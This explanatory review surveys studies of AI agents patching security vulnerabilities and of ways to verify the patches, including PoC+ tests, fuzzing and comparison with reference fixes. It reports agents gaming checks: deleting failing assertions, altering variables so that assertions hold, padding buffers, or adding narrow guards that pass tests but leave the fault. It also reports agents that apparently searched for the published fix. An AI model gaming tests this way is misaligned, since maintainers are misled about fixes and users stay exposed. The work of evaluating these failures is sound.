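The password-manager company 1Password tested newer models on six real vulnerabilities, recent enough that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises the results, and *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes the research. The vulnerabilities were in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, and two AI tools, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. Each one needed changes in several functions, files or code paths.

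The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both with the access their developers grant for security work. Mierczuk and colleagues had the models write a patch in one go, revise it with the help of an automatic validator, or explore the problem freely. They combined these three methods with nine prompts for each vulnerability, which differed in style and in how accurate and complete their information was. Twenty attempts at each combination gave 6,480 patches.

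The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the developers' published fix. An agent can sometimes find a fix online even when the bug is too recent to be in the training data. The remaining 6,080 patches fell into three groups.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and left other behaviour intact | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
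| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share in the first row rose to 31% with correct information about the vulnerability and how to fix it, and fell to 15% with wrong information about the root cause or the direction of the repair. The second row includes patches that rejected valid input as well as malicious input, a mistake a functional test could have caught.

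The study also comes close to counting symptom patches. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows blocked the path to the dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place. In Spring AI, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and so can run an attacker's code. The proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one, but both models often neutralised certain characters in the input instead. A third of 46.1% is about 15%, so at least that share of all the patches treated the symptom, and the last row must contain more. Mierczuk and colleagues mention guard code that satisfied the tests and missed the root cause, but they don't give a total.

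#### Objections to the 1Password study

The headline figure of 26% depends on the mixture of prompts. Wheeler writes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, that a later review by the security company Trail of Bits found that some prompts told the model to apply the wrong repair or forbade it to test. The researchers had also used the default reasoning settings rather than the highest. 1Password defends the setup as representing plausible working conditions, but accepts that its constraints may have limited the agents. For a developer who has good information about a bug, the 31% result is more relevant, and even that may be too low for an agent free to test its work thoroughly.

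Trail of Bits also calculated that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit that the researchers had supplied, which is equivalent to passing a crash replay. 1Password judged only 46% of patches to have closed the vulnerability without adding another. This gap is what one would expect if many patches stopped the known attack but left other routes open. However, the 86% refers to about half of the patches, so subtracting 46% from it would not give a reliable count of such patches.

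*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticises the paper for arithmetic errors, faulty diagrams and neglect of earlier work, including Meta's benchmark. Hussain and the paper's authors all used to work at Trail of Bits, which was OpenAI's partner in a project to patch open-source software, so several people in this dispute have some connection to its subject. The errors are a reason to distrust details of the write-up, but they matter less for the patches, which 1Password has released with its testing tools so that others can reclassify them.

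The study cannot show that the models failed because the vulnerabilities were new. It has no comparison group of older ones, and the researchers chose all six because they needed complicated repairs, which would be difficult whether the vulnerabilities were old or new. Huang and colleagues compared older and newer bugs in the Linux kernel and found that models did only slightly worse on those fixed after the training cutoff.

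The number of patches also makes the averages look more general than they are. With about a thousand attempts at each vulnerability, the results for these six are precise, but 1Password found that success varied considerably between vulnerabilities, so a different six could have produced a very different average.

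## Tests that state what the program should do on the crashing input

A bad patch to PHP's `range()`, a function that lists the values between two limits, passed PHP's suite of about 18,700 tests but failed one new test. PHP's developers had written that test while fixing the same bug, by taking an input that crashed the program and adding the result the program should give. Yu and colleagues call this a PoC+ test, short for a proof of concept plus an expected result. In March 2026 they released PVBench, a set of 209 vulnerabilities that all come with such tests, and measured how many bad patches pass both a crash replay and the existing tests.

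### The bug in PHP's range()

`range(1, 5)` returns five numbers, and `range('a', 'e')` returns five letters. If one argument is a number and the other a string, PHP should convert the string and return numbers. To choose between letters and numbers, the function compares type codes, which are 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. In simplified form, with `a` and `b` for the codes of the two arguments:

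```c
if (a >= 6 || b >= 6) {                  /* at least one looks like a string */
    if (a + b < 12)                      /* the fault */
        return range_of_numbers(start, end);
    /* read both arguments as strings: the crash */
}
```

The type codes of two strings add up to 12, so the programmer assumed that a smaller sum meant at least one argument was a number. But the codes of a floating-point number and an array also add up to 12. In that case the function treats the number as a string, reads memory that does not hold one, and crashes.

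The developers' test calls `range(9.9, '0')`, and its title names this call as the one that crashed. The string `'0'` would give a sum of only 5 + 6 = 11, but `range()` probably uses the array code internally to mark a string that holds a single digit. Le and colleagues give the crashing input for the same bug as `range(9.9, [])`, with a real array.

The developers replaced the sum with two direct comparisons, so the function now takes the numeric route if either code is below 6. The agent kept the sum and added two checks just before the memory access that throw an error if an argument is not a string.

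This patch is better than a handler that returns `null` because it reports the problem, but it rejects a valid call, since the PHP manual allows mixed arguments. A reviewer who did not know PHP well might still approve it. The PoC+ test requires ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, and the patched function produces an error message instead.

No existing test could have rejected the patch, because its new checks, like other narrow guards, trigger only where the original program would have crashed.

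### Three kinds of PoC+ test

Eleven of the 20 projects in PVBench store the expected output and compare it with what the program prints. One test for libxml2, a library that reads XML, contains a schema in which an element is declared as a substitute for itself. A second file holds the error message that libxml2 should print about the circular definition. A patch that skipped the element without printing this message would pass the crash replay but fail this test.

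Four projects check intermediate results. They are libraries, so the crashing input is often a short program that calls several of their functions in order. In a test for HDF5, a library for scientific data, the program describes an array of ten elements, selects part of it, removes the array's size and then requests the selected blocks. The last call used to crash. The developers added checks that this call returns HDF5's failure code and that every other call succeeds.

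The remaining five projects are mostly interpreters, where the crashing input is a script and can contain its own checks. Python used to crash on `sys.remote_exec(0, None)`, a call that should run a script in another Python process. The developers turned it into a test equivalent to this:

```python
for script in (None, 123):
    with self.assertRaises(TypeError):
        sys.remote_exec(0, script)
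```

They also added a neighbouring input, 123, which would expose a patch that only looks for `None`.

To find the expected result, developers usually run the crashing input on the repaired program and record what happens. PHP, LLVM, libxml2 and two other projects have scripts that do this automatically. This is quick, but if the fix is wrong, the script records the wrong result as the expected one, so somebody has to check the result before adding the test.

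### How many accepted patches fail

Yu and colleagues collected 209 vulnerabilities from ten years of C and C++ development. They left out fixes that also added a feature, because the new test might require something the original program never offered. PHP, Python, the compiler project LLVM and the JavaScript engine V8 account for 126 of the vulnerabilities. The most common faults are null pointers (52), failed assertions (40) and writes or reads past the end of a heap buffer (34).

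PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent (a general coding agent) each ran with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025. Each pairing of agent and model made five attempts at each vulnerability, for 6,270 attempts in total. Of these, 2,952 produced a patch that passed the crash replay and the existing tests. The PoC+ tests rejected 1,250 of those patches, a false discovery rate of 42.3%.

| Tool and model | Passed the basic tests | Then failed the PoC+ tests | False discovery rate |
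|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 | 41.7% |
| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 | 49.8% |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 | 42.0% |

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest rate, but it also produced far fewer accepted patches than PatchAgent, so it may have succeeded mainly on easier bugs.

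The outcome depended heavily on the bug. For 65 vulnerabilities, every patch that passed the basic tests also passed the PoC+ tests. For another 59 (28%), every such patch failed them. The tools had mixed results on 71 and produced no acceptable patch for 14. Because up to 30 patches are for the same bug, the 2,952 patches provide less information than the same number of independent patches would. A rough calculation that counts bugs instead of patches gives the 42.3% a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

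For 27 of those 59 vulnerabilities, the tools wrote at least 13 patches that passed the basic tests but none that passed the PoC+ tests. A developer who saw a dozen accepted patches from different tools might take the agreement as a good sign.

Patches for null-pointer faults and stack buffer overflows had high false discovery rates. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because these faults have a standard remedy, a null check or a bounds check, which a model can add without tracing how the bad value arose. Failed assertions were the hardest to patch, but patches for them that passed the basic tests were more often correct.

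#### Newer models

Le and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PVBench, later tested one agent with three newer Claude models on 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust. They used the tests that developers had added with each fix.

| Model | Bugs whose crash stopped | Bugs that passed the developers' new test | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 49 | 43.7% |
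| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 54 | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 68 | 32.7% |

The best model repaired 19 more bugs to the developers' standard than the oldest, but the number of patches that only stopped the crash fell only from 38 to 33. With one run per model and about a hundred patches each, chance could account for some of the drop in the last column. The existing tests were nearly useless for telling the models apart because about 95% to 97% of each model's patches passed them.

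The same study shows that a crashing input reveals little about the right behaviour. For the Go bugs, the crashing input is a short readable program. Giving it to Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of crashes the agent stopped from 69% to 95%, but the share for which it passed the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%. For the C and C++ bugs, the crashing input is usually an opaque file. With or without it, the agent stopped 92% of the crashes and passed the developers' tests for 36%.

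### Why the patches failed

To find out what had gone wrong, Yu and colleagues compared the 1,250 rejected patches with the developers' fixes.

| Cause | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke specified behaviour | 680 | 54.4% |
| Wrong root cause | 515 | 41.2% |
| Poor coding practice | 55 | 4.4% |

The paper's text gives slightly different shares, 55.6% for broken specifications and 39.9% for wrong root causes. The table's counts add up to 1,250, so they are probably more reliable.

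The patch to `range()` belongs in the top row. The agent edited the right function but did not know, or did not check, PHP's documented behavior. More than half of the failures are of this kind, which suggests that an agent needs the manual as well as the right place to edit.

A bug in Python's `ast` module shows a wrong root cause. The module represents a program's source code as a tree of objects, and each class of object has an attribute called `_fields` that lists the names of its parts. This script deletes the attribute and then creates an object:

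```python
import ast
del ast.AST._fields
ast.AST(arg1=123)
```

The function that sets up the object looked up `_fields` as though it were optional. When it found nothing, it continued with a null pointer. It then checked whether `arg1` was in the list of fields, and the general list-search routine crashed on the null pointer.

The agent's null check in the search routine stopped the crash, but the setup function still treats `_fields` as optional. The developers instead changed the setup function to treat a missing `_fields` as an error. According to Python's documentation, every concrete class has this attribute, which supports the developers' change.

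Yu and colleagues put a patch in this category if it changed a different function from the developers' fix. This rule is crude because a bug can sometimes be fixed properly in more than one place. It is less likely to mislabel a correct patch here, because all of these patches had also failed a test.

The patches with poor coding practice vary. One of them, for LLVM, tried to detect an integer overflow by adding two signed numbers and checking whether the sum had become smaller. The C++ standard does not define the result of signed overflow, so a compiler may assume it never happens and remove the check.

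### Bad patches that still pass

A PoC+ test covers one or a few inputs, so Yu and colleagues also read the 1,702 patches that had passed and compared them with the developers' fixes.

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' fix | 1,266 | 74.4% |
| Correct, but harder to understand or maintain | 208 | 12.2% |
| Correct, but slower or needing more memory | 56 | 3.3% |
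| Circumvented a check | 172 | 10.1% |

The 172 patches in the bottom row are symptom patches. When an assertion failed, some agents deleted it, and others changed a variable just before it so that the condition held. When the program ran past the end of a buffer, agents made the buffer much larger without working out how large it needed to be.

A patch that only enlarges a buffer can pass a PoC+ test without fixing the overflow. Suppose a program builds a name tag in a buffer with room for 16 characters, and the crashing input has a name of 20. If an agent raises the size to 1,024, the program prints the right name tag for that input, which is all the PoC+ test can check, but a name of 2,000 characters still overflows the buffer.

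If these 172 patches count as wrong, the number of wrong patches rises to 1,422, or 48.2% of the 2,952 patches from these tools that had passed a crash replay and the project's own tests.

### Good patches that a test rejects

The 48.2% figure is based on treating every patch rejected by a PoC+ test as wrong, but some may have been defensible alternative fixes. The libxml2 test compares an error message with a stored copy, so it could reject a patch that detects the circular definition but words the message differently. Tests that require a particular error code have the same problem.

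Yu and colleagues do not measure how often tests reject a patch that behaves acceptably in a way the developers did not choose. They read the accepted patches to look for hidden faults, but they sorted the rejected ones into three categories of incorrect patch. They also left out fixes that added features, which helps a little because it removes tests that no reasonable repair of the original program could pass.

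This matters most for the 59 vulnerabilities whose patches were all rejected. The agent may have been unable to repair the bug, or the test may have been too strict. The `range()` and `ast` examples are convincing because the documentation supports the developers' position in both cases. The other rejected patches would also need to be checked against the documentation to find out how many are really wrong.

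Le and colleagues acknowledge more openly that some developers' tests may be "overly narrow", and they recommend treating the pass rate as a lower bound on the quality of the patches. They also describe a correct patch to Fiber, a web framework written in Go, that the evaluation script recorded as a failure. The agent had also improved a test in a file that the developers' new test modifies, and the two edits conflicted, so the new test could not be installed. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. The researchers now restore the test files before adding the developers' tests.

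### Writing the test before anyone has fixed the bug

Every test in PVBench came from developers who had already fixed the bug. An agent facing a new crash has no such test, and Yu and colleagues leave writing one from scratch to future work. The test's expected result has to come from a source other than the faulty program.

#### From documentation or a format specification

According to the PHP manual, `range()` accepts a number and a numeric string together, so anyone could have worked out the ten numbers from the manual alone before there was a fix.

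Language models can now do much of this work. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Claude Opus 5 write property-based tests for ten large programs, including compilers and databases. A property-based test states a rule and checks it on many generated inputs. The agent took the rule from documentation for 78% of the tests.

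One of the programs was cronie, which runs jobs at set times on Unix systems. The agent read the manual, wrote a 92-line Python model of the scheduling rules, and compared the model's times with cronie's. According to the manual, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day from Sunday, so a job should run on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, but cronie also listed midnight on Monday.

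The researchers reported 180 bugs found by such tests. Only 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 were wrong results, which a fuzzer with a sanitizer would not detect. When the paper was written, developers had confirmed 109 of the reports and rejected three. Many symptom patches also leave a program that gives a wrong result without crashing, so tests of this kind are well suited to catching these patches.

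*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much such tests miss. It contains 365 bugs planted in Python libraries, chosen so that the libraries' own tests still passed. Agents had to find the bugs with the documentation as their only guide to correct behaviour. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, exposed 83.4% of them, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 exposed 81.2%.

Writing these tests for binary formats can take considerable work. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) describes an earlier tool, Morpheus, that checked 45 implementations of a digital signature format against its specification. It found flaws in several of them that let an attacker forge a signature, but building it took deep knowledge of the format and a lot of manual effort. The paper investigates whether a language model can write the code that generates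 valid and invalid test files.

The larger difficulty is that a specification may not cover the crashing input. Fuzzers produce malformed data, and specifications tend to be vague about it. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) compared two implementations of mobile-network protocols and found 60 cases in which they behaved differently because the specification left something open. In one case, the specification has no rule for a message that names an inactive session, so the maintainers have to choose the expected result themselves.

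#### From a second implementation

If another program reads the same format, a developer can run it on the crashing input and use its output as the expected result. This does not require a repaired version of the faulty program.

The second implementation can be simple. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, one test compared a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB with Python's equivalent. Given an empty text, Python returned an empty text, but ArangoDB returned `null` with a warning. ArangoDB's developers confirmed the bug and merged a fix the next day. A test can also compare two functions within one program. Another test compared two PostgreSQL functions that should agree on the same rows, and one returned `NULL` where the other returned a value. A patch that returns `null` to avoid a crash would fail tests like these.

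About 19% of the agent's tests relied mainly on a second implementation. The method works best when only one answer is right, as in replacing text. On malformed files, two good programs may reasonably disagree. For instance, one may reject the file while the other recovers what it can. *CornerCase* (2026) compares implementations of network protocols. Because the specification allows some disagreements, it has a language model score each one from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to be a real bug. Two programs can also agree because they share a mistake.

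#### From a round trip

Many programs can both write and read a format. If such a program writes a value to a file and reads it back, it should get the same value. A test can check this without anyone having to work out what the file should look like.

Suppose the program that counts pages to print also has a function that writes a selection as text, with "page 7 to the end" written as `7-`. When the counting method reads that text back for a ten-page document, it must return 4. The unpatched method crashes, a handler that returns 0 fails the test, and the true fix passes.

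Jing and colleagues left the central encoding and decoding code out of their benchmark because round-trip tests would find its bugs too easily. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used an agent to test Python packages and found serialization failures, which are errors in converting data to and from a stored form. On manual review, 56% of the agent's bug reports were valid.

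But a round trip can miss a fault that only malformed input triggers. In the temperature program, a function that writes log files would always put the right number in the header, so reading its files back would never reach the fault in `parse`. Starting from the crashing file does not help much either. Suppose an agent patches `parse` to replace any count above 8 with 8. The program then reads three real readings and five zeros from the file, writes all eight to a new file, and reads the same eight back, so the round trip succeeds with the wrong data. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, treats stating such a relation and establishing where it holds as separate tasks, but here the relation holds and is still the wrong one to test because it does not catch the bad patch.

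#### From a language model, with a person checking

A language model can propose the expected result, but if it is shown the faulty code first, it may describe what the code does instead of what the code should do.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 changes to three Python projects and had a model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour and would fail once someone fixed it, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. The model had up to six rounds to revise a test until it passed on the faulty code, which made tests that require the fault more likely. Common test generators also revise tests until they pass on the current code, and a repair agent that wrote tests for its own patch would do the same. If the patch added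 a handler returning `null`, the agent could produce a test that requires `null`.

The simplest precaution is to hide the code from the model. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) keeps only the inputs of the generated tests and has the model work out the expected results from a written description of the task. For a crash, a developer could give the model the crashing input and the relevant part of the manual, but not the program or the patch.

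There is some evidence that this helps. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results for ten real Java bugs from a written requirement alone, and their results agreed more with the requirement than with the program. However, the researchers wrote each requirement by comparing the faulty code with the fix. A developer with an unfixed bug has to find or write the requirement without that help.

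A person still has to check the answer a test expects. In the open-ended part of the experiment by Jing and colleagues, models wrote ordinary tests with fixed inputs, and 59% of the sampled failures came from a wrong expected value. When Naziri and colleagues looked at 30 raw failures from their agent's tests, only nine were real bugs. Their 180 reports had a low rejection rate, but a model had first discarded false alarms, and the researchers had read and reproduced each remaining bug.

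The person should also check that the test still contains the crashing input. Models sometimes narrow the generated inputs until a property-based test passes. Naziri and colleagues' agent once reported a failure in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but its final test no longer produced the input that had caused the failure.

#### Allowing more than one right answer

A developer doesn't always have to choose between acceptable repairs. The temperature program could reasonably ignore a wrong header and return 11, or reject the file. It should never return any other number. The following test uses Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, and assumes that the program exits with status 2 for a malformed file:

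```python
@given(declared=st.integers(0, 100))
@example(declared=20)                       # always include the crashing input
def test_header(declared):
    run = average(f"{declared} 10 11 12")   # runs the program on this file
    if run.returncode == 0:
        assert float(run.stdout) == 11
    else:
        assert run.returncode == 2          # rejected as malformed
```

The early return in `mean` fails because it gives 0 for a header of 20. Forcing the count to 8 gives 4.125. A guard that calls `exit(0)` also fails because it prints no number. Enlarging the array to 100 slots stops the crash but gives 1.65. The corrected `parse` passes, and so does a patch that rejects files with wrong headers. The test also covers other headers, such as 5, for which the original program returned a wrong average without crashing.

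This tolerance can let a bad patch pass if the developer allows too much. If the test for `range(9.9, '0')` had accepted either ten numbers or an error, the agent's patch would have passed. A test should accept an alternative only if the documentation permits it.

It therefore helps to record where each expectation came from. *DEIA* (2026), a system that repairs crashes in apps for Huawei's HarmonyOS, attaches four things to every check: the expected property, when it applies, the signal to observe and the evidence for the property. For the temperature test, the property is that a wrong header never changes the average. It applies when the file contains exactly the readings 10, 11 and 12, and the signal is the printed number or the exit status. The evidence would be a sentence in the description of the file format. If no such sentence exists, the maintainers need to decide what a wrong header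 means before an agent tries to repair the bug.

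## More fuzzing and comparison with a known good fix

Writing a test for the crashing input means working out what the program should do with it, which takes time and is sometimes impossible. A developer can avoid that step by fuzzing the patched program to see whether it crashes again, or by running it and a second version on the same inputs and comparing the results (differential testing). The second version can be the program with the developers' own fix or, if there is no fix yet, the original program.

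### Fuzzing the patched program

A crash replay uses a single input, so an agent could pass it on the temperature program with a guard as narrow as this:

```c
if (g->count == 20) return 0;
```

A fuzzer that starts from the crashing file and changes a few bytes at a time will soon produce a header that declares 21 readings, and the program will crash in the same place.

Many agent-written patches block only one of several routes from a fault to a crash. Shen and colleagues describe an example in mruby. When a Ruby call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array, which the virtual machine then reads. For one kind of assignment, the compiler compares the number of arguments with the wrong constant and leaves them unpacked, so the virtual machine treats an ordinary value as an array and reads memory it should not. An agent added a check for a real array at the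 point of the crash, in the code for changing part of a string. Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way, and a similar assignment to part of an array still crashed the program.

Ordinary fuzzing is not very good at finding these other routes because it is designed to run as much of the program as possible, not to stay close to one bug. Shen and colleagues therefore also used a directed fuzzer, which follows the path of the original crashing input and departs from it at selected branches. In ten minutes, directed fuzzing found a median of 33 further crashing inputs per bug, compared with four for ordinary fuzzing. Other researchers fuzz for much longer. Wang and colleagues, for example, spent twelve hours on patches by Kumushi and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

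A new crash does not prove that the patch is bad. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes an agent that writes crashing inputs. Some of those inputs also crashed the developers' repaired version, either because the fix was incomplete or because the input triggered a different bug. Shen and colleagues avoid most of this ambiguity by fuzzing the unpatched program. They keep the inputs that crash it but do not crash a version with a known good fix, and replay those on the agent-patched version. Without a known good fix, someone has to investigate each new crash.

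### Patches that leave nothing to find

Fuzzing can reject a patch only if some input still crashes the program. The catch block described by Kim and colleagues stops any `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException` from leaving the patched method, so the fuzzer will never detect one, however long it runs. At best, it might find an input for which the calling code tries to use the returned `null` and crashes with a different exception.

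The guard `if (g->count > 8) return 0;` has the same effect in C. It stops `mean` from running past the end of the array, whatever the header contains, so further fuzzing through the same harness finds nothing. Fuzzing might still crash another function that uses `count`, but only if the harness calls it.

A patch can also stop a crash by deleting code. For a bug in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, the contest system Buttercup stopped an overflow by deleting the whole block that extracts metadata from encrypted connections, so no input could trigger a crash there.

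Fuzzing is therefore more likely to catch a patch that suppresses crashes narrowly than one that suppresses them broadly. If an agent received the new crashes as feedback, it might find the root cause, or it might just widen its guard until the crashes stopped.

### AutoPatchBench

Meta released AutoPatchBench in April 2025 to check patches more strictly. It has 136 bugs in C and C++ programs, all found by fuzzing and taken from ARVO. Each bug reliably causes a crash and comes with the developers' fix, which passed fuzzing.

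The first check, which the repair agent can use while it works, compiles the patched program and replays the crash. Afterwards, Meta fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes with the original harness, then compares it with the developers' repaired version.

#### Choosing the point of comparison

The agent and the developers may have changed different functions, so Meta needs a point in the program where both changes have taken effect. Suppose the temperature program has a function `report` that calls `parse` and then `mean`, and that `main` calls `report`. The developers repaired `parse` and the agent put a guard in `mean`. When the two programs reach the changed functions, their call stacks are:

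- `main` → `report` → `parse` (developers' fix)
- `main` → `report` → `mean` (agent's patch)

The lowest function on both stacks is `report`, which Meta calls the lowest common ancestor. A script then uses a debugger to compare arguments, local variables and return values in the first function above `report`, here `main`. For the file that declares 20 readings, `report` returns 11 in the developers' version and 0 in the agent's, so the patch fails. Real functions often have several callers, so the script collects every stack that leads to a changed function and finds the lowest ancestor common to all the pairs. It repeats the comparison on many inputs from the fuzzer.

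Unlike fuzzing, comparing a patched program with the developers' fixed version can catch a patch that only adds an exception handler, because the fixed version gives the correct result for the crashing input. But for some bugs, the crashing input never reached the point of comparison in the developers' version, so the script could not compare results on the input most likely to distinguish a handler from a repair.

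#### Timeouts and random values

If both versions time out on an input, the script treats them as behaving the same. To filter out random values, it runs each input three times and ignores any field that changes between runs. It also ignores every field with "time" or "build" in its name, because Meta had seen false alarms from build numbers, which differ between two programs but stay the same across runs of either one.

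These rules prevent false alarms but can hide real errors. For instance, a patch that stored a wrong value in a field called `flight_time` would pass.

#### Results from 2025

Meta tried several models on the 113 simpler bugs. A model wrote a patch that stopped the crash for about 60% of the bugs, but wrote one that passed every check for only 5% to 11%. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 61.1% and 5.3%. The models are now old, and Meta's basic agent could rewrite only one function from the crash stack, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents. Meta also noticed more superficial patches when a model retried within the same conversation.

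Security experts then read 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the ten minutes of fuzzing and compared them with the developers' fixes.

| | Comparison accepted | Comparison rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Experts rejected | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Total | 12 | 32 | 44 |

Of the 44 patches that passed fuzzing, 39 were wrong. The automated comparison removed 32 of the wrong patches and kept all five correct ones, so its recall, the share of correct patches that it accepted, was 100%. Seven of the 12 patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong, so the comparison's precision, the share of accepted patches that were correct, was 41.7%.

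Meta also reports an accuracy of 84.1%, because the comparison agreed with the experts on 37 of the 44 patches. A script that rejected every patch would have scored higher, agreeing with them on 39. The comparison is still useful because it reduced the number of patches the experts had to read from 44 to 12 without rejecting any good ones.

The perfect recall rests on only five patches, so the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 48%. This matters because other researchers expect such a comparison to reject good patches. Shen and colleagues point out that two programs can behave the same while their intermediate values differ. For example, a correct patch to the temperature program might leave `count` as it is and store the real number of readings in a new field. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection and add that a patch that introduces a related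 vulnerability may match the reference. They use developers' tests instead. The comparison did accept wrong patches in Meta's sample, but the sample has too few correct patches to show how often it rejects correct ones.

### Results with models from 2026

PatchBench, a benchmark by Shen and colleagues, applies similar checks to newer agents. It consists of 213 bugs from C and C++ projects, all chosen because the proper fix is outside the functions on the crash stack. To make memorised fixes less useful, the researchers moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code.

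The comparison with a known good fix covers only the program's final output, such as decoded values or written files, and ignores intermediate state. This requires inputs that the program accepts. In RDKit, a chemistry library, the fuzzer's raw inputs all led to the same failure result, so two very different patches would have looked identical. The researchers therefore wrapped the random bytes in a minimal valid file.

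The table shows five of the 11 agents. Atlantis is Team Atlanta's contest system, run here with newer models, and OpenHands is an open-source coding agent. To pass the behaviour checks, the patched program had to match the reference output, pass the project's tests and cause no new sanitizer errors on harmless inputs.

| Agent and model | Crash replay | Related crashing inputs | Behaviour checks | All checks |
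|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Newer models stop nearly every crash, but many of their patches are still wrong. Of the 207 Codex patches that passed the crash replay, 81 failed a later check, a false discovery rate of 39%. Yu and colleagues found a similar rate, 42.3%, with models from 2025, although the two figures come from different bugs and checks. PatchBench probably overstates the rate for ordinary bugs, because it leaves out bugs that an agent can repair in a function on the crash stack.

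The crash replay also ranks agents badly. OpenHands stopped far more crashes with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash but repaired slightly fewer bugs.

Although the prompt explicitly told the agents to fix the root cause, 41 of the 81 failed Codex patches added a check near the crash that left other routes to the fault open. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per bug increased Codex's share of repaired bugs only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

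#### What the output comparison caught

Without the output comparison, the share of bugs counted as repaired would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. For Codex, 18 patches failed only this check. The researchers read all 18 and found that none had fixed the vulnerability, so the comparison had not rejected any good patches in this group.

Comparing a patch's output with that of a known good fix can catch differences that neither a crash replay nor a fuzzer would report. In assimp, a library that imports 3D models, a loop skipped a face of the model without advancing its counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This stopped the overflow, but the imported model then had a different number of faces than it did with the reference fix.

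In the mruby case, the comparison can catch a second problem with the agent's patch. If the first unpacked argument is an array, the new check passes, and the virtual machine treats that array as the entire argument list. The program then computes a result from the wrong arguments without crashing.

On manual review, 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed every check left part of the root cause in place, because no test input exercised the affected behaviour.

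#### CyberBench

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests newer models. For its 56 repair tasks, it replays the crash and then compares the patched program with the maintainers' fixed version on hidden inputs. A model called Wonder had the highest overall score in November 2026, at 80.36%. This score does not show how often a patch that stopped the crash was wrong, because it also covers 60 tasks in which models had to find a crashing input, and it counts refusals as failures.

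Vals AI also describes a bug in OpenSC, a smart-card library, where three models passed with small local patches, although the maintainers had made a broader change. The comparison can't show whether the broader change was necessary unless the hidden inputs include a case where the local patches and the maintainers' fix behave differently.

### When the reference fix is wrong

Comparing a patch with a reference fix is reliable only if the reference fixes the cause of the crash. ARVO lists a change to the graphics library Skia as the fix for a buffer overflow. According to Shen and colleagues, this change only altered how the program interprets the fuzzer's input, so the crashing input no longer triggered the overflow, but the fault remained. A good patch could fail a comparison with that version. Shen and colleagues inspected every reference fix by hand and discarded bugs whose recorded fix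 missed the root cause.

Fixes for published vulnerabilities are also often incomplete. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities examined in *P2Patch*, researchers wrote attacks that still worked after the official fix.

An unplanned bug usually has no known good fix to compare against, since a developer who already had one would not need an agent to write it. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the original in this situation, but acknowledge that the original is a weaker reference.

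### Comparing the patched program with the original

Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DeepDiff*, develop this idea into a method. They run the original program, *V*, and the patched program, *Vp*, on inputs that did not crash the original. For each such input *x*, the observable behaviour should stay the same:

`Obs(V, x) = Obs(Vp, x)`

Any input that breaks this rule is a witness, which a developer can run to see what the patch changed.

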